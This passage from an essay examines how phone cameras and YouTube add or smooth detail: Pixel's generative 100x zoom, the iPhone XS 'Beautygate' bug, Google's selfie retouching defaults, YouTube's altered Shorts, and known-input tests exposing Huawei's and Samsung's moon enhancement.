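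No people judged the pictures in that contest, and four of the six perceptual measures don't use the original. The theorem also defines naturalness as statistical resemblance to real images, which is different from user approval. De Ridder's viewers liked colours they found a little unnatural. A phone could stop boosting colours without losing any naturalness, so the theorem doesn't justify boosting them. It applies where the capture has lost information, and the size of the tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness depends on how much was lost. A longer lens or a better burst of frames preserves more information, which makes the choice between blur and invented detail less severe.

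### Google's generative zoom

Google brought this choice to ordinary phone photography in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro. The phone still merges bursts of frames at up to 30× magnification, as older Pixels did, but it uses a generative model from 30× to 100×. Google first called this feature Pro Res Zoom and now calls it Pro Zoom.

The phone's longest lens magnifies 5× and has a 48-megapixel sensor. A 100× picture covers a twentieth of the width and height of that lens's view, or 1/400 of its area, so about 120,000 pixels record the subject.

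According to Google's *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera*, the phone captures several frames, analyses the scene and rebuilds the distant image "with new, detail-rich pixels". A diffusion model does the rebuilding. Developers train such models by adding more and more noise to images and having the model learn to reverse the process, according to Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025). An image generator starts from pure noise, but the Pixel's model starts from the blurry crop and adds the textures that its training makes likely. Diffusion models usually work through many steps, but Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a single-step version that runs entirely on the phone and takes a few seconds. It uses the shapes and colours present, then "fills in the rest of the missing information". This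 is generated detail in the sense used earlier, and Google is fairly open about it.

The phone saves the unprocessed picture beside the enhanced one and records the use of AI in the file. Google also told Android Authority that the phone applies special tuning when it detects a person, to prevent "inaccurate representation". To show why this is needed, the website ran a different diffusion program eight times on the same low-resolution face, with identical settings. The enlarged pictures showed eight slightly different people, with different eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. These are like eight random choices for the uncertain pixel, and at most one of them can be right. The test face was itself AI-generated and the program wasn't Google's, so the experiment shows how the technique can behave, not how the Pixel treats faces.

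Leaving people out of the enhancement visibly worsens some pictures. In Android Authority's *Here are the 20 best and worst 100x zoom photos we took* (2025), four pedestrians look like stickers on a promenade because the flagpoles and bricks around them are sharper. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* found that many distant faces looked painted, although one woman standing closer came out in remarkable detail. Google apparently accepted these results to avoid giving someone the wrong face. The same reasoning would apply to a number plate or a street sign, where a small mistake also changes who or what the picture shows.

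### What reviewers found

Buildings came out best. Android Authority's reviewers praised the sharp numerals on a clock tower, straight rows of bricks, and the giant D of the Domino Sugar sign in Baltimore, which one of them photographed from across the harbour. Tom's Guide was enthusiastic about fur, wood grain and the larger words on about a dozen signs.

The failures were often absurd. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) compares CNET's 100× photograph of a passenger jet to a young child's drawing. The wings were extremely thin, the right engine was detached from its wing, and the nose looked tacked on. A Reddit user photographed a Mario Kart display in a shop, and the lettering no longer resembled the English alphabet. In photographs by the website's own reviewers, a signpost seemed to show a bear riding a bicycle, and a ship's name, Spirit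 of Baltimore, looked closer to Cyrillic.

Google had advised photographing wildlife at 30× to 60× zoom, probably because fur is hard to fake convincingly. Yet its promotional article, updated in March 2026, shows an egret and a deer at 100×.

The successes are harder to assess than failures such as a ridiculous aeroplane, which anyone can recognise. One reviewer called the bricks and the slats of some shipping containers "spot-on as far as I can tell". In another picture, processing added clear screws to a pulley and braiding to its rope, neither of which was visible before. Both details may well be real, but the reviewer does not mention inspecting the pulley, and the photograph alone is not enough to confirm them. Reviews of this kind mostly measure naturalness, because a reviewer needs a better view of the real object to notice a wrong screw.

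A few testers did get a better view. The Tom's Guide reviewer also photographed the moon through a smart telescope and found that many of the phone's craters were convincing but not entirely accurate. Allison Johnson of The Verge compared the phone with a Nikon P1100, a camera with a very long optical zoom, and explained that it is hard to be sure how something should look when it is miles away.

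The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, extends the range to 120× and still relies on generative AI. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, tested the larger XL model for a week. In good light he could read a sign across a park that he could barely make out by eye, and see the grooves around a carving on a 500-year-old step well. But the photograph of the sign also showed a faint pattern on the glass panes of a doorway in the same building. When he checked, the real panes had no pattern.

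The phone did much worse in dim light. When Bhutani photographed a can from across his room, its text came out as gibberish, as did a road sign in poor light. He suggests that large sculpted shapes give the model clear boundaries to follow, while small print does not. This fits the theory, since the model has to invent more when the capture contains less information. But gibberish is a fairly safe error because nobody will believe it. An error like the pattern on the glass can go unnoticed, and Bhutani caught it only because he could check the door.

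Many owners did not know that the phone was inventing anything. *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reports that after a partial lunar eclipse in late August, proud owners posted crisp pictures of the moon as proof of how good their cameras were, and other Pixel users spent days making fun of them. A year earlier, Kellen's site had found that most of its sample pictures were just cleaner versions of the originals. Together, these observations make the feature harder to judge, because a tool that is usually right gives its owner little reason to look at the saved original.

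### Different artifacts

Isaac Reynolds, the product manager for the Pixel camera, sees generative AI as a continuation of earlier phone software. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts," he told The Verge for *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* (2025). He says phone software has long identified subjects and improved detail, with side effects that engineers later removed in updates. He considers a diffusion model "pretty good at killing the artifacts".

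He has a point about the history. Every phone picture contains estimated colour values, and older software made mistakes too, such as showing benches through a passer-by's head.

Critics reply that the new artifacts are different because they look real. According to Android Authority, the Pixel's older zoom drew its extra detail from small shifts between frames, while diffusion adds detail from patterns in thousands of similar images. Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025) quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who wrote that the software's purpose is "to make up details that seem reasonable to assume are there".

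The critics have the better argument here. Speckle, blur and ghostly benches look like faults, so viewers can tell not to rely on that part of the picture, but they have no such clue when a letter is crisp and incorrect. Killing artifacts, in Reynolds's sense, makes a picture more natural but not necessarily more accurate. For example, turning the grey pixel black or white removes the artifact but doubles the error.

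The disagreement also depends on what people want from the picture. Android Authority's August article notes that at 100× the photographer couldn't see what was there either, and that most people won't know or care as long as the image is believable. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025) asks whether it matters how the phone made a photo if its owner likes the result. It may not matter for a picture of a deer on a hillside. But people also use a long zoom to find out what is there, as Bhutani did with the sign, and for that purpose a believable guess is worse than a blurry image.

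### Training restoration on what people like

Measures of error have their own weakness, because they can reward pictures that look wrong, as another contest at the 2026 NTIRE workshop shows. *The First Controllable Bokeh Rendering Challenge at NTIRE 2026* (Seizinger, Vasluianu et al., 2026) asked teams to add the soft background blur of a large lens to sharp photographs. The organisers had photographed each scene at several apertures, so they could compare every entry with a real photograph. They ranked the entries by three measures of accuracy, and four photography experts separately rated them from 1 to 10.

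The most accurate entry and the experts' favourite each came fourth in the other ranking. The organisers concluded that the two rankings "correlate only weakly", but the published ranks of all ten entries, including two baselines from the organisers, give a correlation of about 0.75, which is fairly strong. The two rankings largely matched on which entries were good and which were bad. Among the five most accurate entries, the correlation is −0.6, so the more accurate ones tended to do worse with the experts. The theory predicts a conflict here, but those five entries' ratings all lie between 7.37 and 7.58, and with only four raters the order could easily be chance.

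The most accurate entry averaged the output of two models. In one of its pictures, two misaligned blur shapes appeared on top of each other, and the organisers suspect that combining the outputs caused this. Averaging tends to reduce squared error for the same reason that grey does, but it can also produce a shape that no lens would make.

One response is to train restoration software directly on people's preferences. *DSPO* (2025) adapts direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training, to enlarging real-world photographs. Training on pairs of outputs, one marked as preferred, makes the model more likely to produce the preferred output and less likely to produce the rejected one. This method does not need a separate program to predict people's scores. *DP²O-SR* (2025) also applies preference optimisation to this task.

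The uncertain pixel shows how such training could affect accuracy. Suppose the judges see only the restored pictures, and they like white. If training pushes the software from choosing white 60% of the time to choosing it 80% of the time, the pixel will be wrong 44% of the time, which is slightly better than before. If the judges like black and training makes the software choose black 80% of the time, the pixel will be wrong 56% of the time. Accuracy improves or worsens depending on whether the judges prefer the likelier color. In both cases the output also has the wrong proportion of black and white, so the more popular picture is less natural in the theorem's sense.

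People reject melted faces and impossible aeroplanes, and training a model to avoid these probably makes many pictures more accurate. Judges can reward fidelity directly if they see the original alongside the restored versions. Without the original, they can't penalise a plausible mistake, however many judges there are.

Automatic scores can have a similar effect without any new votes. Two of the six measures in the NTIRE perceptual score, MUSIQ and MANIQA, are networks trained to predict people's ratings of image quality. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a contest that ranked software meant for phones by this score and by speed on a phone chip. Two other measures in the score compare the result with the original, so accuracy had some influence. But pixel-by-pixel error, which decided one of the two rankings in the larger contest,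 did not count.

Even efforts to reduce hallucination can leave this problem alone, because the word has more than one meaning. Kwon, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient High-Resolution Image Editing with Hallucination-Aware Loss and Adaptive Tiling*, work at Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge on software that edits photographs on a phone according to written instructions. They define hallucinations as unrealistic elements that the instruction did not ask for, such as distorted faces or floating objects, and they found them in about 30% of the images that models generated from their test set. Their remedy is an additional penalty during training:

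$$L=L_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda L_{\text{hallucination}}$$

A second model marks the areas of each image that look unrealistic. The penalty grows with the size of those areas, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In a study with 46 participants, the system reduced hallucinations by 14% to 51% compared with earlier methods and improved overall quality by 18% to 48%.

This is a sensible goal for editing, since someone who asks for rain in the background no longer wants an exact record. In a zoom photograph, the same penalty would apply to the detached engine on CNET's airliner but probably not to the pattern on Bhutani's window, which looked realistic.

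## Smoothed faces in phone photos and online video

Selfies are easier to check than zoom photographs because people know their own faces from the mirror. In 2018, owners of a new iPhone could therefore see that their pictures had changed, but they couldn't tell why.

### The iPhone XS fault

Soon after Apple released the iPhone XS and XS Max in September 2018, owners complained that selfies made their skin look too smooth. Many suspected a hidden beauty filter. One of them, quoted in PetaPixel's *‘Beautygate’* (2018), asked Apple to remove the "automatic and god-awful skin-smoothing effect". The suspicion was reasonable because, as VentureBeat explained, the selfies resembled the output of popular apps that automatically smooth away blemishes.

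Lux's *iPhone XS* (2018), by the makers of the Halide camera app, found no filter that targets faces. The phone smoothed a lemon and a sheet of coarse paper exactly as much as a face, which a beauty filter presumably would not do. The article attributes the smoothing to stronger noise reduction. In one comparison, the iPhone XS exposed a frame for 1/120 of a second where the older iPhone X took 1/60, and shorter exposures are noisier, so the software has more noise to remove. The article also suggests that merging exposures evened out the light and shade on skin, which makes it look smoother even when the detail survives.

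Later in October, Apple told The Verge that the cause was a bug in Smart HDR, its system for merging exposures, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Admits iPhone ‘Beautygate’ is a Camera Bug* (2018). Unlike Google's HDR+, Smart HDR captures frames with different exposure times. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs any movement, so the software needs a short exposure as its base frame. For selfies, it sometimes used a longer one. The front camera lacks the rear cameras' optical stabilisation, which counteracts a shaky hand, so the longer exposure came out soft.

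A made-up example shows why this looked like retouching. Suppose a shaky hand moves the image across the sensor at 120 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/120 of a second smears each point over one pixel, and an exposure of 1/30 smears it over four. With the longer exposure, a pore two pixels wide blends into the skin around it, while the eyes and mouth, which are hundreds of pixels wide, look almost the same.

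Apple's explanation also accounts for the lemon's softness, since a blurred base frame softens everything in the picture. Halide's test could rule out a filter aimed at faces, but it couldn't distinguish noise reduction from motion blur. Using a tripod might have distinguished them, because it would have stopped the camera shake but not the noise reduction.

At the end of October, Apple released iOS 12.1, which made the front camera choose the sharpest frame. PetaPixel's *iPhone ‘Beautygate’ Skin Smoothing IS Gone in iOS 12.1* shows one owner's selfies from before and after the update, and the second has visibly more skin detail. Two selfies are weak evidence. Apple might also have called an unpopular filter a bug, so the lemon is a better reason to believe its explanation than the company's own word.

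AppleInsider's *The iPhone XR isn't a $1,000 flagship* reported that the pores on the reviewer's face were easy to see after the update that fixed the smoothing, and welcomed this mainly as an improvement in photo quality. VentureBeat thought it debatable whether the photos would be "better" overall, and suggested that some camera makers might have left the softer results alone. A manufacturer that did this because customers liked the results would have turned a bug into a sycophantic setting without changing any code. Flattering bugs may also last longer because fewer people report them.

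### Morrison's mislabelled selfies

Before Apple explained the fault, the YouTuber Jonathan Morrison posted two selfies and said he had taken them in portrait mode on Google's Pixel 2. Hundreds of people commented. A few days later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Planning to Fix 'BeautyGate' Skin-Smoothing Camera Effect in iOS 12.1 Update*, he revealed that both came from an iPhone XS Max.

Commenters had judged by the label. In *Portrait mode selfie fools both Pixel and iPhone fans*, Potuck quotes one Pixel supporter who wrote "#nobeautygate" under an iPhone selfie, and an iPhone supporter who wrote, "Good photo, but i prefer xsmax camera!" Morrison advised, "don't let a preconceived notion or headline skew your judgement".

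Morrison's test shows that some critics saw what they expected to see, but it can't show how many, because people chose whether to comment. It also provides little evidence about the fault itself. Morrison took one picture in a vehicle and the other in a studio, as AppleInsider (2018) noted, and Smart HDR chose the wrong frame only some of the time. If it chose correctly for both pictures, the people who saw no smoothing in them were right. Some commenters told Morrison they would have preferred a blind comparison. It would have been better still to show the same selfie to two groups, tell one that it came from a Pixel and the other that it came from an iPhone, and ask both how smooth the skin looked.

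The owners had complained correctly that some of their selfies were too smooth, but they were wrong to infer from the flattering result that Apple had meant to flatter them.

### Google's default, on and then off

In 2019, Google deliberately made the Pixel 4 retouch selfies by default. Isaac Reynolds, who later defended the Pixel's generative zoom, explained the approach in an interview that Digital Trends summarised. His team asked wedding photographers how they retouch pictures of their clients, and decided not to make faces thinner, lips larger or noses smaller. It considered skin smoothing acceptable because it would remove "what you look like today that isn't you". Reynolds gave the example of the red mark that appears when someone rests their face on a hand for too long, which the camera would try to remove. The camera would also brighten the face to give it a glow.

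This is a thoughtful distinction, and in a sense it aims at accuracy, since the picture should resemble how the person usually looks. But the red mark was there when the photo was taken, and the software, unlike a wedding photographer, can't ask the person where it came from.

A year later Google reversed the default, leaving retouching off on the Pixel 4a, 4a (5G) and 5 unless the owner turned it on. Google wrote in *More controls and transparency for your selfies* that photos can harm people's mental wellbeing when they don't know that an app has applied a filter, because such filters "quietly set a beauty standard". Many other manufacturers at the time had a smoothing or beauty mode on by default, according to Ausdroid, though Digital Trends had noted that iPhones offered no built-in retouching.

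Google also published guidelines for other developers, and Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) gives the reasoning:

- **Off by default.** People can infer from automatic retouching that their appearance needs correcting. In Google's research this was one of the most common concerns.
- **Clearly indicated when on.** The app should show that retouching is active both in the live view and after the shot. Owners forget which setting they chose, and the live view doesn't always match the final picture.
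- **No talk of "beauty".** Words such as "beautification" and "touch up" imply that the unedited face looks bad. Google's own phones use "Face retouching", and an editing pen replaced the sparkles on the icon.
- **Explained.** Apps should let people compare retouched and unretouched pictures on one screen, since subtle changes are hard to see otherwise.

Google's camera app would also explain what each setting altered, such as skin texture or the tone under the eyes, according to Android Authority's *Google will turn selfie retouching off by default with new Pixel phones* (2020). Trusted Reviews reported that Google renamed the mildest level of retouching from "natural" to "subtle". Of all the changes in wording, this one did the most for accuracy, because "natural" suggests that the photo hasn't been edited.

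### Whether hidden filters harm people

The main research behind the guidelines was an ethnographic study, a close observation of how people live, in the United States, Germany, India and South Korea. Google's Wellbeing Lab and its Pixel team ran it together, according to Experientia's *Google's ethnographic research on selfies*. According to the guidelines, 80% of the parents in Google's studies worried about filters, and two thirds of teenagers said that peers had bullied them over how they looked in selfies. In a 2019 survey by the American academy of facial plastic surgeons, 72% of members had seen patients who wanted surgery to improve their selfies.

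These figures show that selfies worry people, but they aren't a test of Google's claim about not knowing that a filter is on. That would require comparing people who know with people who don't. Attitudes also varied by country. Telangana Today's *Indians emerging as prolific users of filters in selfies* (2020) reports that Indian respondents, unlike German ones, had little concern about the effect of filters on their children, and that people in South Korea widely accepted filters as normal.

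Independent research gives stronger evidence that filters can do harm. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, some participants used a slimming filter on themselves, while others watched someone else use it or used a filter that didn't change their appearance. The first group fared worst and had more thoughts typical of body dysmorphia, a distorted, unhappy view of one's looks. The researchers attribute this to people comparing their real appearance with the altered version.

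That result supports Google's decision to leave retouching off, but it gives less support to the company's emphasis on awareness. People can make the comparison only if they know the two versions differ, so an indicator on the screen might not protect them. The experiment also used a slimming filter, whereas Reynolds's team had ruled out changing the shape of faces. The University of Newcastle published interviews with young people who had edited their own pictures and so knew about the changes. One said editing had led them to want the same changes in real life, and then to get lip and cheek filler. Surveys have also linked filter use to low self-esteem, though people who already dislike their looks may use filters more.

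Filters also benefit the person pictured. The Star's *How using beauty filters can affect one’s self-image and confidence* (2024) covers a study in which each participant saw either the original or the filtered version of a face. Participants found the filtered faces more attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. Someone choosing a profile picture could reasonably want that effect, but the participants were judging character from changes made by software. The British Psychological Society calls filters a double-edged sword because people who use them to meet a beauty standard also reinforce it.

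There is decent evidence that some filters harm some of the people who use them, but much less that hidden filters do. Even if hidden filters don't harm users, there is still a case for leaving retouching off, because owners who never chose a filter can't tell others that their picture has one.

### Retouching defaults in 2026

Google still leaves Face Retouching off by default on the Pixel 11 Pro XL, and users can set it from subtle to "smooth" (Triggs, 2026, *Which phone has the best portrait camera mode?*). Triggs also describes the lighting effects in the iPhone's portrait mode, including Studio Light, which lowers contrast for a softer look.

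Reynolds no longer expects one rendering to suit everybody. He told The Verge that the gap between what any two people want from a camera is "growing dramatically", and that more people want pictures they consider authentic (quoted in Gruber, 2026). His team responded with the Pixel 11's Camera Looks.

Turning off retouching disables only the processing that the manufacturer calls retouching. Noise reduction can still remove pores from the image, and the ordinary tone settings can still lighten a face, as they may have done in the selfies that Han and Kwak collected with skin smoothing off.

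### The altered Shorts

Phone owners at least see the processed picture before they send it. In 2025, people who made Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, found that the site had changed their videos after publication.

On 27 June a Reddit user posted screenshots of one Short at different resolutions and argued that AI was adding and removing details. This was weak evidence because compression also changes detail, and YouTube normally rescales and compresses every video, as Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) points out. In August the musician Rhett Shull made a better comparison, between copies of the same Short that he had uploaded to YouTube and Instagram. The YouTube copy gave his face what he called an "oil painting effect". According to Windows Central's *It just looks wrong*, he also pointed out differences in his hair, the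 wrinkles and logo on his shirt, and the guitar strings over the pickup. Instagram also compresses videos, so his original file would have been a cleaner reference. Still, video makers had an advantage over the iPhone owners of 2018, because they knew what their videos looked like before uploading them.

YouTube confirmed the changes on 20 August. Rene Ritchie, its liaison to video makers, wrote on X that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts, using "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur, denoise and clarify them, "similar to what a modern smartphone does when you record a video". In 2018, as an Apple commentator, Ritchie had called Morrison's test "uniquely entertaining and enlightening" in *Trolling iPhone XS selfie haters with a Pixel 2 twist*.

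The BBC then brought the story to a wider audience. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025), the BBC reported that creases in clothes looked sharper, skin looked smoother or more textured, and ears sometimes warped, though viewers could often see these changes only by comparing two copies of a video. YouTube did not answer when the BBC asked whether video makers would be able to turn the processing off.

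Ritchie's description accounts for most of these effects. Denoising a face and then sharpening it leaves crisp outlines around skin that looks like plastic. An artist called Mr. Bravo runs his videos through a VCR to make them look like the 1980s, and the same processing removed this deliberate grain as noise. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) quotes his complaint that the results looked "completely different to what was originally uploaded".

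Much of the argument that followed was about whether this counted as AI. YouTube said it had not used generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that machine learning is a branch of AI and that YouTube was using the term "machine learning" to obscure this. The Atlantic noted that diffusion models also work by cleaning up noisy images, which might explain why the altered videos looked AI-generated. The resemblance is weak evidence, because plenty of denoising software doesn't use a diffusion model. But YouTube's denial doesn't show that the videos were faithful to the originals. Any trained network can add detail that wasn't in the recording, and a distortion such as a warped ear is an error whether or not the network is called generative.

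The comparison with smartphones has a similar weakness. The processing may well have been alike, but TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* stresses that a phone enhances a picture before its owner first sees it, while YouTube changed videos that their uploaders had already approved. Phone owners who dislike the result can delete the picture or take another. Many Shorts also come from phones, so YouTube was probably smoothing some faces that a phone had already smoothed.

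On 26 August Ritchie announced that YouTube was working on an opt-out. In October the company began using AI to enlarge videos uploaded below 1080p, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube to Use AI to Sharpen Millions of Lower-Resolution Videos* (2025). This time it announced the change in advance. HotHardware's *YouTube Rolls Out Auto AI Upscaling For Low Quality Videos* notes that YouTube promised to keep the original files, let video makers opt out, and label the enlarged version "super resolution" in the quality menu.

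By default, YouTube may still automatically adjust a video's brightness, colour, clarity, sharpness or resolution, though it does not adjust every video, according to its help page *Video & audio quality enhancements*. Video makers can opt out by unticking a box in their channel's advanced settings, but only on a computer and only for future uploads. Viewers can switch an enlarged video back to its original resolution, but the help page mentions no equivalent option for sharpness or colour.

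### Who was being pleased

In a selfie, the customer is also the person pictured. Google first chose a default that flattered that person, then changed it to put their wellbeing, as Google understood it, ahead of flattery. Both defaults were meant to serve the owner, who could override them. Apple's bug also flattered owners, but enough of them objected that Apple fixed it.

On YouTube these roles belong to different people. The company says it enhances videos to improve the viewing experience, which also serves YouTube if people then watch for longer. It did not tell The Atlantic why it ran the Shorts experiment. Some people speculated that YouTube wanted a more uniform look across the site. It is also unclear whether viewers liked the result. Under Shull's video, 11,000 people liked a comment mocking YouTube for a feature that "no one asked for", though Shull's followers were not a neutral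 sample. Without knowing whether viewers' approval drove the experiment, it is hard to say whether the processing was sycophantic or just badly tuned.

The harm to video makers is clearer. Shull worried that people would think he had used AI to make his videos or was cutting corners, and so would trust him less. He can now untick the box, but people who appear in someone else's videos can't do so themselves. In one of the first clips to attract attention, the musician Rick Beato interviewed Mike McCready, the guitarist of Pearl Jam. Beato's channel controls the setting that affects how McCready's face looks.

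## Moon photographs and the tests that exposed added detail

Rhett Shull could show what YouTube had done to his face because he had another copy of the video. People who photograph the moon with a phone have no second copy, and few own a telescope to check the result. From 2019 onwards, several testers solved this problem by photographing objects and pictures whose contents they already knew. In this method, called a known-input test, the tester compares the device's output with the input and looks for anything the device added or removed.

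### Why the moon is easy to learn

The moon turns once on its axis in each orbit, so the same side always faces the Earth. PhoneArena's *Concluded* points out that this makes it fairly straightforward to train a model to restore lost lunar detail. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) notes that the moon is also static, shows little depth and always has the same light source. Its phase changes, and its apparent tilt varies with the hour and the viewer's latitude, but the craters keep their places relative to one another.

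A model that enlarges photographs can learn the moon's actual markings, but with number plates it can learn only what letters look like, not which letters are on a particular plate. In the earlier example of a pixel that is either black or white, a model that has located the moon's disc might assign 99% probability to one colour. Choosing at random in proportion to the odds then gives an expected squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.48 when the odds were 60 to 40. The conflict between a convincing picture and an accurate one almost disappears, provided the object really is the moon and looks the way it usually does.

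Phones need software to produce detailed photographs of the moon. The longest lens on Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra is equivalent to a 230 mm lens on a full-frame camera. The moon is about half a degree wide, so it takes up about 6% of the width of that lens's view, or a little over 200 pixels on the 10-megapixel sensor. At 100× zoom, the phone has to produce about 120 pixels of the finished 12-megapixel picture from each pixel it measured. Two hundred pixels are enough to show the dark plains and the largest craters, so a phone's moon photograph normally contains some real lunar detail, and the dispute was about the remaining detail.

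### Samsung's account

Samsung explained its method in English in March 2023. According to The Verge's *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy*, the text seemed to be a lightly edited translation of a Korean article from the year before. The method is part of Scene Optimiser, a camera function that recognises common subjects and adjusts the picture to suit them. Scene Optimiser has recognised the moon since the Galaxy S21 series of 2021.

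Samsung says the camera first detects the moon and marks the area it occupies, using a network the company trained on lunar shapes from full moon to crescent. The camera does not recognise a moon obscured by clouds.

Next, the software lowers the brightness so that the moon doesn't appear as a white blob. It also darkens the background, and Samsung says that an early-evening sky will look darker in the photo than it was. If the owner keeps the moon in view for more than 1.5 seconds, a function called Zoom Lock combines optical and digital stabilisation to hold it steady.

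When the owner presses the button, the phone confirms that the detail enhancement should run, then takes more than ten frames and merges them to reduce noise. According to MobileSyrup (2023), this applies at 25× zoom or higher. Apart from the darker sky, the process up to this point resembles the burst photography other phones use for ordinary scenes.

The last step is a neural network that removes the remaining noise and, in Samsung's words, works to "enhance the details of the image even further". Samsung doesn't say where the extra detail comes from. The company's flow chart shows the enhanced picture being compared with a "Reference with high resolution", and The Verge suspected that the extra detail was added at this stage.

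Samsung's support page labels its diagram of this step a "data learning process", so the comparison probably took place while Samsung was training the network. In this kind of training, developers give the network poor pictures and adjust it until its improved versions resemble sharp originals. The network's settings can encode what the lunar surface usually looks like, so a phone could add craters to a picture even though the finished network contains no photograph of the moon.

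Owners who want a photo without this processing can turn Scene Optimiser off in the camera settings.

### Huawei's Moon Mode

The first big dispute concerned the Huawei P30 Pro, which came out in 2019 with a 50× zoom and a feature called Moon Mode. That April, Wang Yuekun, a columnist at the Chinese review site FView, argued that the phone was adding existing lunar imagery to people's photos. According to Android Authority's *HUAWEI P30 Pro 'Moon Mode' stirs controversy* (2019), which calls him Wang Yue, he photographed the moon from several angles and used the mode on other objects.

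In one trial he reportedly edited a pair of underpants onto a picture of the moon, and the phone reshaped them into something like a crater. Other Chinese users reportedly got moons from a picture of Pluto and from a classical text in a round frame. These inputs were well chosen because sharpening alone would make the original objects clearer rather than turn them into lunar features.

Android Authority could not reproduce the results on its own P30 Pro. FView fired Wang soon afterwards and called his claims a "serious mistake", though his dismissal isn't evidence about the camera either way.

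Huawei replied that Moon Mode recognises and optimises details but "does not in any way replace the image". It argued that replacing images would take an unrealistic amount of storage, since the camera recognised more than 1,300 kinds of scene. That argument is weak because only one of those scenes is the moon, and a picture of it takes up no more storage than an ordinary photo. The denial was also narrow, because a network could draw learned craters onto a blurry disc without replacing the image.

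Zing Gadget describes a Huawei patent application from February 2019 in which the camera recognises the moon in the preview, focuses on it and collects several frames at different exposures. This is compatible with Huawei's denial but doesn't settle the question, because a patent application doesn't have to cover everything a product does.

By 2023, some writers treated the accusation as fact. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) says that Huawei simply overlaid a stored picture of the moon. Wang's trials gave good reason to suspect that the phone added detail, but they did not show that it used a stored picture.

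### Input's investigation

In January 2021, Raymond Wong, who reviewed phones for the technology site Input, photographed the moon with a Galaxy S21 Ultra at 100× zoom. The photo showed clear craters, while an iPhone had produced an overexposed blob. Readers suspected a trick, and the YouTuber Alexi Bexi posted a video in which the phone seemed to add lunar texture to a blurry object that only looked like the moon. Wong's long investigation for Input cleared Samsung.

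Wong first photographed a clove of garlic on a black background, and the phone added nothing. A fellow reviewer, Michael Fisher, had the same result with a ping-pong ball on a black blanket, even when he lit the ball with another phone's flash. These trials could reveal added detail only if the software misidentified the garlic or the ball as the moon, because otherwise the moon enhancement would not run.

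Wong also photographed a picture of the moon on his monitor and again saw no added texture. This was closer to a sound test, but he used an ordinary picture from Google Images, so if his photo had shown sharp craters, they could have come from that picture.

Max Weinbach, then at Android Police, searched the camera app's files for stored moon textures and found none. He found a function called SetMoonWeight in the enlargement software and suspected that it involved a machine-learning model trained specifically for the moon. The function was the most revealing discovery in the article, but Wong, who was tallying his colleagues' opinions, counted Weinbach's findings in Samsung's favour because the files contained no ready-made picture.

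For his final test, Wong photographed the moon with a Sony camera and a rented 600 mm zoom lens, then laid the result over the phone's picture. The surfaces matched almost perfectly. He argued that a phone pasting in a stock image of the moon could hardly match the angle so exactly.

This comparison couldn't settle the question, because the pictures would have matched under every explanation. Software that can align a burst of frames can also align a stored picture, and a model that starts from the blurry moon in the frame already has the moon at the correct angle. The sharpness might have given Wong more reason for suspicion. The Sony recorded the moon about 1,200 pixels wide and the phone's sensor about 200, yet the phone's picture had more detail in the craters. The Sony's trouble with focusing may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

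Samsung told Input that the phone applied no overlays or texture effects, "because that would cause similar objects to share the same texture patterns" if the recognition software misidentified an object. That reasoning provides a useful test. If the software mistakes something else for the moon, any lunar texture in the photo must have come from the software.

### The blurred moon on a monitor

In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos photographed an image of the moon from which he had removed detail. According to MobileSyrup, he downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it. He then displayed it full-screen on his monitor, turned off the lights and zoomed in with his phone from the other end of the room. The resulting photo showed distinct craters. MobileSyrup identifies the phone as a Galaxy S23 Ultra, although Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post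 Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) notes that the user hadn't named the model.

The dark room and the distance made the disc resemble a moon in the night sky, which the recognition software needed. The shrinking and blurring were there to rule out innocent explanations. A picture 170 pixels wide can't contain any pattern that repeats more often than every two pixels. If the moon filled the picture, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of its surface. The blur then weakened the patterns that were left. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by

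$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

Software can in principle undo this by dividing by the same factor, but rounding and noise limit how much detail it can recover. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps. Suppose $\sigma$ is 3 pixels, and a group of craters repeats every 6 pixels with a contrast of 50 steps. The blur multiplies that contrast by 0.007, leaving about a third of one step, and rounding destroys nearly all of it. A pattern that repeats every 30 pixels, such as the edges of the dark plains, keeps 82% of its contrast. Sharpening could therefore make the edges of the plains crisper, but it could not recover the craters.

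Merging more frames wouldn't have helped either because, as ibreakphotos put it, there was "no detail to recover in the first place".

His next test addressed the possibility that he had blurred the picture too little and some trace of the craters survived. He placed a plain grey square on the blurred moon and photographed the screen again, and the phone gave the square a moon-like texture, as both The Verge and Android Authority (2023) reported. Sharpening can't do this, because it adds back the difference between an image and a blurred copy, and inside a uniform square the two are identical.

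He also put two blurred moons side by side in one picture. The phone added detail to one and left the other blurry, so the blurry one showed what the same lens and sensor recorded without the enhancement.

### Trials that did not work

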